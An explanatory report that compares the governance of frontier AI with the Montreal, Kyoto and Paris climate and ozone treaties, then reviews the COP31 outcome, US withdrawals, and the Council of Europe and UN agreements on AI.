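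Companies could make cooperation easier or harder. The experts in the 2026 survey gave primary responsibility for most AI risks to the developers of general-purpose models and to governments and standards bodies. There are so few of these developers that regulators can at least identify them easily. States also control things that these firms need, such as advanced chips, and Chesterman cites American export controls on them. But he also notes that the Trump administration declined to enforce the broader export rule it had inherited, so states may have this power and not use it. Blomquist and colleagues worry that calling AI safety a shared global responsibility could place too little responsibility on the leading developers and their governments.

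### How individual efforts add up

Barrett's treaty models assume that each country's effort adds to a common total. Other public goods work differently. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, set out three rules:

- under summation, the amount of the good is the sum of all contributions;
- under the weakest-link rule, it is the smallest contribution, as when neighbours each build one section of a flood wall and the water comes over the lowest;
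- under the best-shot rule, it is the largest contribution.

Barrett's *Why Cooperate?* applied similar categories to states. His table, reproduced by the research group AI Impacts (2016), puts climate change under aggregate effort, disease eradication under weakest link and asteroid defence under single best effort. Barrett also added the categories of mutual restraint, where states have to refrain from something, such as spreading nuclear weapons, and coordination, where they only need a common standard.

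Suppose ten countries with equal emissions agree to halve them. If one refuses, the other nine still achieve nine tenths of the planned cut, and they can make up the difference by cutting about 56 percent each instead of 50. Small emitters could stay out without much effect, and Anomaly gives Monaco and Montenegro as examples.

Now suppose that ten AI developers can each cause a disaster. The numbers here are purely illustrative. Nine of them carry a risk of 0.1 percent a year and the tenth carries 5 percent. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster in a year is

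1 − (0.999⁹ × 0.95) ≈ 5.9 percent.

Making the nine careful developers perfectly safe lowers the overall risk only to 5 percent, while bringing the careless one up to their standard lowers it to about 1 percent. An agreement among the nine could therefore cover 90 percent of developers and still leave about 85 percent of the risk.

This example does not strictly follow the weakest-link rule. Small independent risks nearly add up, as emissions do, so nine risks of 0.1 and one of 5 come to about 5.9. The careless developer matters so much because its risk is 50 times that of each of the others, and a very large emitter outside a climate treaty would matter for the same reason. The other nine emitters could make up for it by cutting more than they promised, but the nine careful developers can offset little of the careless one's risk because they cannot reduce their own below zero. The weakest-link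 rule fits theft better, because if several laboratories hold equally dangerous models, a thief only has to break into the worst-guarded one.

Hirshleifer found that people neglect weakest-link goods less than goods that follow the summation rule. If one neighbour builds a low section of the flood wall, nobody else's section can protect that neighbour's house, so the neighbour gains little from free riding. This is encouraging for AI only if a careless developer fears a disaster as much as the others do. A developer that thinks the danger is exaggerated, or would rather take the risk than lose the race, has no such reason to improve. Barrett's table accordingly lists enforcement as difficult for weakest-link goods, unless coordination alone is enough.

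Weakest-link problems also give stronger participants a reason to help the weakest. One failed state can prevent the eradication of polio, so rich countries benefit from paying for vaccination there. The equivalent for AI would be to give a careless developer better safety methods instead of only threatening it with penalties. But this is riskier than sending vaccines, because safety methods can also make AI more capable.

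Several AI risks do not depend on the least careful developer. Some build up from many smaller harms, which *Against racing to AGI* calls accumulative risk. Each developer or user who shows restraint removes a share of the harm, much as with emissions. Deliberate misuse can also come from a careful developer. AI Impacts considers a government that uses superintelligence to keep the benefits for its own country or its political allies, and classes preventing this as mutual restraint. In that case, the most capable country may pose more danger than the least careful one.

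Research on how to control AI is closer to the best-shot rule, because one team's solution could in principle serve everyone. AI Impacts, which assumed that governments would lead AI development, expected some country to make a serious attempt at a solution if there were no race. But Hirshleifer found that best-shot goods are the most neglected. These views are compatible, because one country may gain enough to pay for some research, but much less research than would be best for the world. Even if the research succeeds, somebody still has to persuade the careless developer to use the result.

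Two developers' risks may also overlap completely. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) models two developers of AI that improves itself. Each developer gains 1 by going ahead, and both lose r from the danger.

If the risks add up and r is 0.75, the result is another prisoners' dilemma. Two developers who both go ahead lose 0.5 each. If only one goes ahead, it gains 0.25 and the other loses 0.75.

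If r is 1.5 and a second developer adds no risk, a developer that goes ahead alone loses 0.5 and the other loses 1.5. Neither has a reason to start, but once one has started, the other can reduce its loss to 0.5 by joining in. The essay's author, a game theorist, thinks this is closer to the argument that others will build the technology anyway, so one might as well have the benefits. The author also would expect the default in such a game to be not building it.

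The kind of agreement needed depends on whether the risks from different developers add up or overlap. If they add up, persuading one of two developers to stop halves the danger, but if they overlap completely, the danger stays the same unless both stop.

### Whether the comparison helps

Writers who draw lessons for AI from climate diplomacy often start with its timing. In *After Paris*, Perlo (2025) notes that governments began holding UN climate conferences (COPs) before there was a strong scientific consensus, and dates an extremely strong consensus on the human causes of warming to 2001. At the first conference in 1995, Angela Merkel, then Germany's environment minister, said that countries had to look for common ground despite their disagreements. Perlo wants governments to draft an AI agreement now so that it is ready if severe risks become real.

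The example shows that governments can start negotiating under uncertainty. But the early start led to Kyoto, which Perlo himself says failed to stem global emissions, so the example is not evidence that an early treaty works. He also concedes that nothing in climate diplomacy closely parallels the security rivalry over AI or the concentration of computing power.

Josephine Schwab, who works on climate governance and foresight, argues in *What AI governance can learn from climate* that people in AI safety neglect three decades of relevant experience. A reader who works on climate replied that many of her parallels were true but offered little to act on, and seemed mainly to show how hard it is to act wisely on such problems. Schwab responded by proposing to make measured capability thresholds a legal condition for releasing a model, to put those who leave an agreement at a disadvantage, and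 to campaign through existing political channels.

Schwab's answer partly supports the objection. She takes the thresholds and the penalties for leaving from the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, and cites the Paris Agreement as a warning because countries could leave it without penalty. She therefore uses the climate treaties mostly as examples of what to avoid. She also admits that rapid progress has made it difficult to set benchmarks for AI.

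The campaigner's essay gives another reason to be careful with thresholds. Many people came to see 1.5°C of warming as a cliff edge, although the science pointed to separate thresholds at different temperatures. When 2024 became the first full year above 1.5°C, campaigners had to explain that the cause was not lost. The campaigner sees a similar fixation on the date when AI will match human abilities. A capability threshold can still usefully mark where a duty begins, as long as governments do not present everything below it as safe.

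The same essay offers two lessons that apply even if AI and climate change have different causes. Climate campaigners long treated adaptation, or preparation for the harm that prevention misses, as surrender, and it remains underfunded. They also dismissed China as an obstacle before it became the main builder of clean energy. The lesson about China is less certain for AI, since China had a commercial reason to make solar panels and may have no similar reason to hold back its AI developers.

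Many researchers prefer to compare AI with nuclear technology, because both have military uses and could cause global harm. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that make this comparison. Critics object that AI is a general-purpose technology, software is hard to detect, private firms lead the research, and no event like Hiroshima has produced agreement about the danger. They raise many of these objections against proposals for an AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

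Hatz accepts the differences but thinks the comparison is still useful because it supplies concepts such as deterrence, shows which policies are likely to fail, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. According to one study in the review, the Soviet Union rejected the 1946 American plan for international control of atomic energy because it saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. An AI agreement that permanently fixed one country's lead could fail for the same reason. However, the 43 works in the review are not enough to establish how useful the analogy is, because Hatz selected only works that draw on nuclear history to make recommendations for AI.

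The climate comparison can be defended in a similar way, because it can help explain how negotiations stall and why wide membership may achieve little, even though the technologies differ. It is misleading when treated as a template. A system of national pledges suits climate change because every cut in emissions helps, but a similar system for AI could leave most of the danger in place if a few developers cause most of it.

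In his review of Barrett's book, Anomaly argues that the idea of a public good is useful because some outcomes are plainly good for everyone, whatever their moral views, and that Barrett stretches it too far when he applies it to bans on human cloning. A stable climate comes close to meeting this standard, and avoiding an AI catastrophe meets it. A halt to superintelligence does not, because many people think the technology would do more good than harm. Advocates of a halt therefore still have to persuade people that it is desirable, which they can't do just by pointing out that states free ride.

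### AI's own effect on the climate

AI also affects the climate directly. The International Energy Agency projected in 2025 that electricity use by the world's data centres, including those that do no AI work, would more than double from about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024 to about 945 in 2030, or just under 3 percent of global consumption. According to Resources' *Four Lessons from Energy and Climate Policy for Governing Artificial Intelligence*, AI, including its surging demand for power, was the main topic away from the central stage at CERAWeek, the energy industry's largest annual gathering. AI can also help with climate work, and United Nations University asks whether the emerging rules on AI could serve that purpose. These direct effects are separate from the analogy between AI and climate change. They make AI one more industry that can raise or lower emissions, and governments can treat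 it as they treat others, for example through carbon prices and rules on new power plants. AI's emissions and its safety are also separate problems, since a data centre that runs entirely on solar power could still train a model that its developer cannot control.

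## Why did the ozone treaty work better than the climate treaties?

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 nearly ended the use of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Yearly greenhouse gas emissions, however, are higher now than when states adopted the Kyoto Protocol in 1997 or the Paris Agreement in 2015. People who want an AI treaty often cite Montreal as proof that governments can act in time. This precedent is more encouraging if Montreal worked because of its design, which others can copy, than if it worked because ozone was an easier problem.

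### The Montreal Protocol

Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet radiation that causes skin cancer and cataracts. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and spray cans, would drift upwards, break apart and release chlorine that destroys ozone. Governments responded slowly. In March 1985 they adopted the Vienna Convention, which committed them to research and data sharing but set no limits on CFCs. Two months later Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey published measurements of a deep seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, soon known as the ozone hole. Governments agreed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, and it took effect in January 1989.

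These dates give some support both to people who trust foresight and to people who think only a crisis moves governments. Diplomats were discussing CFCs before the news of the ozone hole and had a framework ready when it came. States accepted binding international cuts only after that news, but before scientists had proved that CFCs caused the hole.

The first version of the Protocol was modest. Members had to freeze their consumption of five CFCs at the 1986 level from mid-1989, then cut it to 80 percent of that level from mid-1993 and to 50 percent from mid-1998. They also had to freeze consumption of three halons, which are used to fight fires. The Protocol defines a country's consumption as what it produces plus what it imports, minus what it exports, so a government mainly has to watch a few factories and its ports. Developing countries that used little of these chemicals could follow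 the schedule ten years late.

Halving CFCs would have slowed the damage without stopping it. The Protocol achieved more because its members could tighten it quickly. At one of their regular meetings, they can bring forward the deadline for any chemical already on the list. If they try and fail to reach consensus, a two-thirds majority can decide, provided it includes most of the developing countries voting and most of the developed ones. The new deadline binds every member about six months after the official notice, and no parliament has to ratify it. In 1990 the members agreed to end the use of the five CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date for developed countries to 1996. Adding a new chemical takes longer because it requires an amendment that each state has to ratify.

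The ozone treaty's expert panels report at least every four years on the ozone layer, the effects of its loss and the available substitutes. The panel on substitutes includes engineers from the industries that use ozone-depleting chemicals, so before governments set deadlines, they can find out which ones companies could meet.

Two other parts of the Protocol dealt with countries that might have stayed out. Members had to stop importing the controlled chemicals from non-members, and later stopped exporting to them. They also restricted some products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. A country outside the treaty therefore lost more of its market each time another country joined. In the earlier example of 100 countries, a country lost 1.5 by joining. If each member's trade restrictions make an outsider lose 0.05, joining becomes the better choice for every remaining country once there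 are 31 members. Members had their own reason to enforce the restrictions, which kept CFC factories from moving abroad.

The Multilateral Fund, which the Protocol's members set up in 1990, used payments instead of penalties. Developed countries pay into it, and it covers the extra cost to developing countries of switching to other chemicals. The two groups have equal numbers of seats on its executive committee. The first three-year budget was $160 million, with another $80 million to be added if large countries that had held back, chiefly China and India, joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Every UN member state eventually ratified the Protocol.

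The treaty's members have phased out more than 99 percent of the controlled chemicals, according to Down To Earth's *World Ozone Day* (2025). Infostart's *Fény az alagút végén* (2026) reports that the World Meteorological Organization gave the same figure in September 2026. The full scientific assessment of 2022 projected that, if current policies remain in place, ozone would return to its 1980 level by 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. A new assessment is due in 2026.

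Recovery takes so long because the old chemicals stay in the air for decades, and the weather can hide it in any one year. In 2025 the hole was smaller than the average for 1990 to 2010. In 2026 it was the largest in a decade, according to The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026). American government scientists attributed this to an unusually strong polar vortex, the belt of winds that traps cold air over Antarctica. The hole reached 10.5 million square miles, and they estimated that it could have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger with the amount of ozone-depleting chemicals in the air in 2000. They still expect the hole to recover by the 2070s.

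### How much was due to the design

A few chemical companies made nearly all the world's CFCs. The largest, DuPont, supplied about a quarter of them, and CFCs were only a small part of its business. DuPont dropped its opposition to international limits in 1986, a year before the Montreal Protocol. A government that wanted to limit CFCs therefore had few firms to persuade, and DuPont, the most important one, expected to sell the replacements.

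The ozone treaty's benefits were also unusually large compared with its costs. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein reports in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) that American officials expected the Montreal Protocol to cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it about $3.6 trillion in benefits over many decades, mostly by preventing skin cancer. They expected benefits of about $1.4 trillion even if no other country acted. For the Kyoto Protocol, Sunstein cites an academic estimate of $325 billion in costs to the United States and $12 billion in benefits. These figures are rough, but the difference is far too large to blame on estimation errors. The United States gained from cutting CFCs whatever other countries did, so the treaty's most important member hardly faced a collective action problem.

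Cheap substitutes were partly a result of regulation, though. DuPont had cut back its research on alternatives in the early 1980s, when new limits looked unlikely, and resumed it when limits looked likely again. Electronics firms that cleaned circuit boards with CFCs found they could often use water instead, or skip the cleaning. Companies had little reason to look for these options until they had a deadline.

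The pesticide methyl bromide, also covered by the Protocol, allows a partial test, because the rules were much the same but good substitutes were harder to find. Developed countries were supposed to stop using it by 2005, except where growers had no workable alternative. American strawberry and tomato growers lobbied for exemptions, and for 2005 the other members allowed the United States more than a third of its 1991 consumption. The exemptions shrank over the following decade. So the same treaty worked more slowly when the replacement was expensive and the users were well organised.

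Favourable conditions can explain why the United States and a few other rich countries wanted to cut CFCs. They explain less well why China and India joined, or how a promise to halve consumption became a complete phase-out within five years. The trade restrictions, the fund and the power to change deadlines account for much of that. Frontier AI also has few producers, but it lacks a good substitute, so setting a deadline and letting industry find an alternative would not work in the same way.

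Countries have since used the ozone treaty to limit climate change as well. Many companies replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons, which don't damage the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases, so in 2016 the treaty's members adopted the Kigali Amendment to phase them down. Scientists estimate that the amendment will avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100 (Braun, 2023, *Ozone layer recovers, limiting global warming by 0.5 Celsius*). The US Senate approved it by 69 votes to 27 in 2022, with support from American manufacturers that sell substitutes for hydrofluorocarbons. Senators had been much less willing to accept limits on carbon dioxide.

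### The Kyoto Protocol

Kyoto also set binding limits, but only for rich countries. China, India and other developing countries had no targets. Thirty-seven industrialised states and the European Community agreed to cut their combined emissions to an average of about 5 percent below the 1990 level over 2008 to 2012. The target was a cut of 8 percent for the Community and 6 percent for Canada, and it would have been 7 percent for the United States. Countries could meet part of their target by buying emission permits from each other or by paying for projects that cut emissions in developing countries.

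The argument for this division was that rich countries had caused most of the warming so far and could best afford to act. In July 1997, before the negotiations had finished, the US Senate resolved by 95 votes to 0 that the United States should not sign any climate agreement that limited developed countries' emissions without also setting scheduled limits for developing countries in the same period, or that would seriously harm the American economy. President Clinton's government signed the Protocol in 1998 but never asked the Senate to approve it, and President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001.

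Like Kyoto, the Montreal Protocol treated developing countries more leniently, but it set a date for their cuts to begin and helped pay for them. Kyoto set no such date, which mattered more over time because China overtook the United States as the largest emitter of carbon dioxide around 2006, before the first Kyoto targets applied.

Kyoto's enforcement was also weak. A country that missed its target had to make up the shortfall plus 30 percent in the next period, so the penalty only affected countries that accepted another target. Canada's emissions were far above its limit when its government announced in December 2011 that it would withdraw, saying that compliance would mean spending about 14 billion Canadian dollars on foreign permits. The withdrawal took effect a year later, and the other members could not penalize Canada after it left.

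Every country that remained bound by its target in the Protocol's first period complied, although nine had to buy permits or credits, according to a 2016 study by Igor Shishlov and two colleagues. A treaty can achieve such a record by requiring little of the countries that stay and letting the others leave. Much of the total cut in emissions came from the collapse of heavy industry in the former Soviet bloc in the early 1990s, before the Protocol existed. Worldwide, emissions grew by an average of 1.7 percent a year from 1990 to 2015, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026).

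Extending Kyoto was slow, too. In 2012 its members agreed on new targets for 2013 to 2020, but three quarters of them had to ratify the amendment, and it did not enter into force until 31 December 2020, the last day of the period it covered.

### Pledge and review under the Paris Agreement

The Paris Agreement removed the features that had kept countries out of Kyoto by letting countries choose their own targets and having developing countries set them too. Governments submit new pledges every five years. Between pledges, they hold a global stocktake, which compares their combined progress with the aim of keeping warming well below 2°C and trying for 1.5°C. The first stocktake ended in 2023, and the second will conclude at COP33 in 2028 (Down To Earth, *After COP31 failure, UN climate chief calls for overhaul of climate diplomacy*). A committee can help a country that falls behind but cannot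 punish it.

Thomas Hale, a political scientist at Oxford, offered a reason why such a soft agreement might still work. His *Catalytic Cooperation* (2020) argues that for many countries the main obstacle to climate action is a lack of reasons to start, more than a fear that others will free ride. He pointed to three features of the problem. Climate action often benefits whoever takes it, for example through cleaner air or new industries. Countries, cities and companies also differ widely in how willing they are to act, so some will act without waiting for the rest. Their action can make it cheaper, or politically easier, for others to follow.

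Suppose that clean power costs 100, coal power costs 70, and each doubling of the number of clean plants lowers the cost of clean power by 20 percent. The first buyers pay 30 more than they would for coal power. Clean power costs 80 after one doubling and 64 after two, so a government can then choose it on cost alone. An agreement that gets the first buyers to act, and has every country review every few years whether it can do more, could achieve what a treaty relying on penalties could not. It would achieve much less where early action does not make later action cheaper, as with flying or cattle so far.

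Clean energy has grown since 2015 much as Hale's theory would predict. In *Transcript of remarks made by UN Secretary-General António Guterres* (2026), Guterres told leaders in Antalya that solar power supplied 1 percent of the world's electricity ten years ago and met nearly three quarters of the growth in demand last year. Electric cars have risen from one in a hundred car sales to nearly one in three. According to a UN Environment Programme (UNEP) summary in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), solar and wind power have grown faster than even the most optimistic forecasts.

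The pledges have improved much less. New ones were due in February 2025, and 163 parties had submitted theirs by 9 November 2026, according to a draft in UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026). If every country fully carried out its pledge, emissions in 2035 would be 11 to 15 percent below their 2025 level, but UNEP's pathway for returning to 1.5°C by 2100 requires a 45 percent cut. If Hale is right, the cycle should produce larger pledges as clean energy gets cheaper, but this round is weak evidence that it does.

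### How much warming Paris has prevented

UNEP publishes an Emissions Gap Report every year. It projects warming by 2100 under current policies and under the pledges that countries have made.

| Year of the report | Current policies | Pledges carried out in full |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 3.1°C | 2.6 to 2.8°C |
| 2025 | 2.8°C | 2.3 to 2.5°C |
| 2026 | 2.8°C | 2.6°C |

The figures for 2024 and 2025 come from PBL's *UNEP Emissions Gap report 2025* (2025), and those for 2026 from Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026). The 2026 report also gives 2.1°C if countries meet their longer-term net-zero targets as well as their pledges.

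Small yearly changes in the warming outlook are weak evidence of what governments did. A change of method accounted for 0.1°C of the improvement in 2025. The outlook then got worse in 2026 because the United States had left the agreement and researchers had revised past emissions upwards, as a co-author of the report explains in NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* (2026). Removing the American pledge also made the gap between pledges and policies look smaller, but otherwise policies moved little closer to pledges overall.

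Any estimate of the agreement's effect depends heavily on what one thinks would have happened without it. Simon Stiell, who heads the UN climate secretariat, said in *Strengthening climate multilateralism for a new era of delivery* (2026) that the world would be heading for well over 4°C without UN climate cooperation, compared with around 2.6°C if countries implement all current pledges. The UN draft text that counted the pledges was worded more cautiously, attributing the 4°C to "some projections" from before the agreement.

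UNEP starts from a lower figure. In 2025 it said that projected warming had fallen from 3–3.5°C since states adopted the agreement, as Tạp chí Môi trường's *New climate pledges only slightly lower dangerous global warming projections* reports. Current policies are expected to lead to 2.8°C, which is 0.2 to 0.7°C lower. Measuring against current policies is the better way to estimate progress so far, because it does not count promises that governments have yet to keep. By this measure, projected warming has fallen since Paris by about as much as the Kigali Amendment alone should prevent, if countries comply with it.

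The Paris Agreement can't be credited with all of that fall either. Solar panels were getting cheaper long before 2015, helped by German subsidies and then by Chinese factories, and much of the later growth in solar power might have happened without the agreement. If Aklin and Mildenberger are right that governments adopt climate policies for domestic reasons, the treaty's share is even smaller. UNEP says the agreement played "a key role" in lowering the projections, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *By the end of the century, the planet will be 2.8°C warmer* (2025). Many governments did prepare plans and targets because Paris required a pledge, but a country could also pledge what it had already decided to do.

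Emissions growth has slowed from 1.7 percent a year before 2015 to 0.8 percent since 2016. If it had continued at the earlier rate, yearly emissions would now be about 8 or 9 percent higher, or roughly 5 billion tonnes. Some of the slowdown is probably due to the Paris Agreement, but we can't observe what emissions would have been without it. Emissions in 2025 were still 58.4 billion tonnes, close to the 2024 level, and the data are too uncertain to show whether they have peaked.

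### The consensus rule in Belém and Antalya

The Paris Agreement leaves the most important choices to each government, but countries still meet every year to agree on guidance, finance and common aims. They decide these matters by consensus because they failed to agree at the first COP in 1995 on when a majority should be enough. They have used draft rules of procedure, without the section on voting, ever since.

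The chair of the talks has some discretion to decide whether anyone has objected. In Cancún in 2010, the Mexican president of the talks declared a text adopted despite Bolivia's protest. Devex's *The 3 big outcomes of COP30's final plenary* recounts that in Belém, Brazil, in November 2025, the COP30 president had already approved several texts when Colombia objected that they did not mention phasing out fossil fuels. Negotiators hurried to find a solution, and the texts stood.

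At COP30 in Belém, dozens of countries wanted plans to move away from fossil fuels and to reverse deforestation. Brazil avoided a larger fight over these plans, and the countries settled for two "roadmaps" outside the formal UN process, according to Carbon Brief's *COP30*. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 10–21 November 2025* (2025) adds that Brazil was to report on both at the next COP. This compromise saved the Belém decision by postponing the dispute until that meeting, in Antalya.

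A cover decision is the overall political statement of a COP. It usually contains few new duties, but governments use it to show the direction they agree on. Türkiye held the presidency of COP31 and Australia led the negotiations. Their proposed cover decision, the Antalya Pact, consisted of two texts, one for members of the climate convention and one for members of the Paris Agreement. An early draft called for a faster phase-out of fossil fuels. The last draft left fossil fuels out, but proposed raising electricity's share of the world's final energy use to 35 percent by 2035 and capturing billions of tonnes of carbon dioxide.

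Murat Kurum, the Turkish president of the COP, acknowledged in the closing session that there was no consensus, so the texts were not adopted. Hindustan Times' *No deal* reports that no cover decision had failed this way since the Copenhagen summit of 2009. Ireland's climate minister, Darragh O'Brien, refused on behalf of the EU to endorse a pact that did not even mention fossil fuels. The United Kingdom also opposed the draft. Panama complained that it relied too much on carbon capture and weakened earlier decisions. India, speaking for a group of developing countries, had objections about rich countries' historical responsibility but was prepared to accept the text. Saudi Arabia and Russia had resisted stronger wording on oil, gas and coal.

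Accounts differ on who caused the failure. Chatterjee and Kung of the Third World Network, an advocacy group critical of rich countries, blame the EU. In *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (2026), they say that the EU threatened to walk out unless the text mentioned the move away from fossil fuels, while many developing countries were ready to accept a weak pact. Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock* cites officials close to the Turkish presidency, who say that Saudi Arabia had accepted a reference to fossil fuels based on earlier decisions, and that the EU then objected to wording on trade. Both accounts rely on unnamed sources with an interest in blaming someone else. It is on record that the EU, Britain and several vulnerable countries used the consensus rule to block a text they thought too weak.

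In Antalya, countries that wanted more also used the consensus rule, which people usually criticise for letting the least willing country hold back the rest. It is unclear whether a majority vote would have passed a stronger text or passed the weak one over the EU's objection. Hindustan Times counts more than 130 countries in favour of restating the commitment on fossil fuels, which would be about two thirds of those taking part. Chatterjee and Kung say that groups with more than 100 members did not support including the Brazilian roadmap. Fewer than 200 countries belong to the talks, so the two figures cannot describe the same question. Some countries may have supported the general commitment but not the roadmap, and some disagreed with their own negotiating group.

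Some reports described the draft as if it had been adopted. CBS News' *U.N. COP31 climate conference ends with no agreement* correctly reported the failure but then described what negotiators expressed "in the agreement". On 3 December Stiell confirmed that the pact had "failed to find consensus", so its targets have no official standing. The electricity target survives only as a voluntary pledge that around 80 countries signed, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026).

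Countries did adopt many smaller decisions. The presidency said that they had agreed on 36 agenda items, while Daily Sabah's *COP31 adopts 46 climate decisions as Türkiye secures $26B* counts 46 decisions under the convention, Kyoto and Paris. Among other things, the countries:

- moved the Adaptation Fund, which helps poorer countries prepare for climate damage, entirely under the Paris Agreement;
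- set up a technical group to improve the indicators that measure such preparation;
- created a platform to help the least developed countries carry out their adaptation plans;
- agreed on how a programme of talks on climate finance will run in 2027 and 2028;
- extended a programme on helping workers and communities through the energy transition until November 2029.

Donors promised the Adaptation Fund about $50 million, compared with its target of at least $1.2 billion for 2026 to 2029, according to Down To Earth's *Fractured outcome at COP31 as rich nations block progress on key issues* (2026). At COP30, countries set a goal of tripling adaptation finance by 2035, but at COP31 in Antalya they could not agree on the amount to triple.

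They also failed to agree on the items most directly related to cutting emissions. They reached no decision on the programme meant to encourage deeper cuts after Saudi Arabia and Russia objected to the draft, according to the Centre for Science and Environment, an Indian think tank. They did not adopt guidance on what future pledges should contain or an agenda item on how the talks make decisions. Under the draft rules, all three move automatically to the next COP, in Ethiopia in 2027.

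Stiell has proposed linking successive COPs in a multi-year strategy, giving his secretariat a stronger advisory role and holding more talks between the yearly meetings. These changes might stop a presidency from producing its final text only hours before a summit ends, as happened in Antalya. None of them would introduce voting, and countries that fear being outvoted can use the consensus rule to block it. The members of the Montreal Protocol avoided this problem by writing the majority rule into a treaty that every member then ratified.

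### The United States and the climate agreements

The United States sent nobody to COP31, its second absence in a row. It could not have blocked the Antalya Pact without attending, so its absence does not directly explain the failure, but it does affect what countries can achieve afterwards. American emissions rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025, far more than any other country's, because of higher electricity demand and a recovery in coal power. A rich country that has left also offers no money when poorer ones ask for finance.

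The United States has left the Paris Agreement twice. President Trump's first withdrawal took effect in November 2020, and the country rejoined under President Biden in February 2021. Trump ordered a second withdrawal on his first day back in office, and it took effect on 27 January 2026. Members must give one year's notice to leave and can rejoin without penalty.

In January 2026 Trump also ordered the government to withdraw from the climate convention itself and from the IPCC. Leaving the convention takes at least a year after the UN receives written notice, so the United States was still formally a member when COP31 met. The IPCC has no treaty to leave, so withdrawing from it means that the government stops funding it and sending delegates, though American scientists can still take part if somebody else nominates them.

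A US withdrawal from the convention could last longer than one from the Paris Agreement, because only members of the convention can belong to Paris. A future president who wanted to return to Paris would first have to rejoin the convention. The Senate approved the convention in 1992, and American lawyers disagree about whether a president could rejoin on the basis of that vote or would again need the approval of two thirds of the Senate.

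## What have governments agreed about AI so far?

Governments have agreed only one binding treaty specifically on AI, and it sets no limit on how capable a model may be. Their other agreements on AI are non-binding, though some set up lasting institutions or regular meetings. The United States once supported most of the UN's plans for AI but now opposes several of them, a reversal similar to its withdrawal from the Paris Agreement.

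### The Council of Europe convention

The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law is a binding treaty. The Council of Europe's 46 member states negotiated it with the EU and 11 other countries, including the United States, Canada and Japan, and it opened for signature in September 2024.

Members of the convention must ensure that their public authorities use AI in ways that respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must assess the risks of AI systems, give people a way to challenge uses that seriously affect their rights, and consider whether to ban or suspend particular uses. The members will meet as a Conference of the Parties, as under the climate convention, and within two years of joining each must report on what it has done. The treaty has no court and no penalties, so members would have to settle disputes by negotiation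 or other peaceful means they agree on.

The treaty exempts most of what worries people about frontier AI. It does not cover national defence, and members need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, though these must still comply with international law. It also exempts research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A company could therefore train a very dangerous model, and the treaty would not apply until the company released the model or tested it in a way that put people's rights at risk.

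The convention also gives companies leeway when they release AI systems. Its rules apply in full to public bodies and to firms working on their behalf. For all other firms, each government may apply the rules or take "other appropriate measures" of its own choosing. A country can therefore join the convention and regulate its AI developers much as it did before. The negotiators wanted to protect people from unfair or unaccountable uses of AI, and the convention is useful for that purpose despite its exemptions, because police forces, courts and welfare offices are public bodies.

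Ratification has been slow. The EU ratified on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), after the European Parliament consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Interest, *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Albania's signature a month later brought the number of signatories to 21 (Council of Europe, 2026). The EU counts as one signatory, but agreements it concludes also bind its 27 member states, so the signatures cover 47 countries.

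The convention takes effect about three months after five signatories, including at least three members of the Council of Europe, have ratified it. The EU counts towards the five but not the three, because it is not itself a member. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists at least ten signatories that have not ratified, including Canada, Japan, Iceland and Israel. The United States signed under President Biden.

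China took no part in negotiating the convention and has not signed it. Once the convention is in force, its members can invite other countries to join, but only if every member agrees.

### The UN's resolutions and its yearly dialogue

UN General Assembly resolutions do not bind governments as treaties do, but they can set up bodies. If a resolution passes without a vote, no government cared enough to oppose it openly.

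In March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a US-led resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI without a vote, as Mishra (2024) reported in *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*. China was one of its 123 co-sponsors, according to the Morning Star. In July China followed with a resolution on helping developing countries build their own AI capacity, which the United States supported. Oneindia's *UN Adopts Resolution with China and US Support* reports that China's ambassador, Fu Cong, said the initiative was a response to the widening AI gap between rich and poor countries. He also attacked American plans to restrict investment in Chinese AI, so the two governments were cooperating on these texts while competing over the technology.

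Governments adopted the Global Digital Compact in September 2024. They took another eleven months to agree on how its scientific panel and dialogue would operate, and the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 in August 2025, again without a vote. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting at which governments, companies, researchers and citizens' groups discuss AI outside military use. Its two co-chairs write a summary at the end. Because governments don't negotiate the summary, a single objector cannot block it, whereas one can block a decision at a climate summit. For the same reason, governments don't have to follow the summary's recommendations.

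The first dialogue took place in Geneva in July 2026, and governments plan to hold the second in New York in 2027. The main achievement so far is the wide attendance in Geneva, and even that depends on funding because small delegations need help with the cost of attending.

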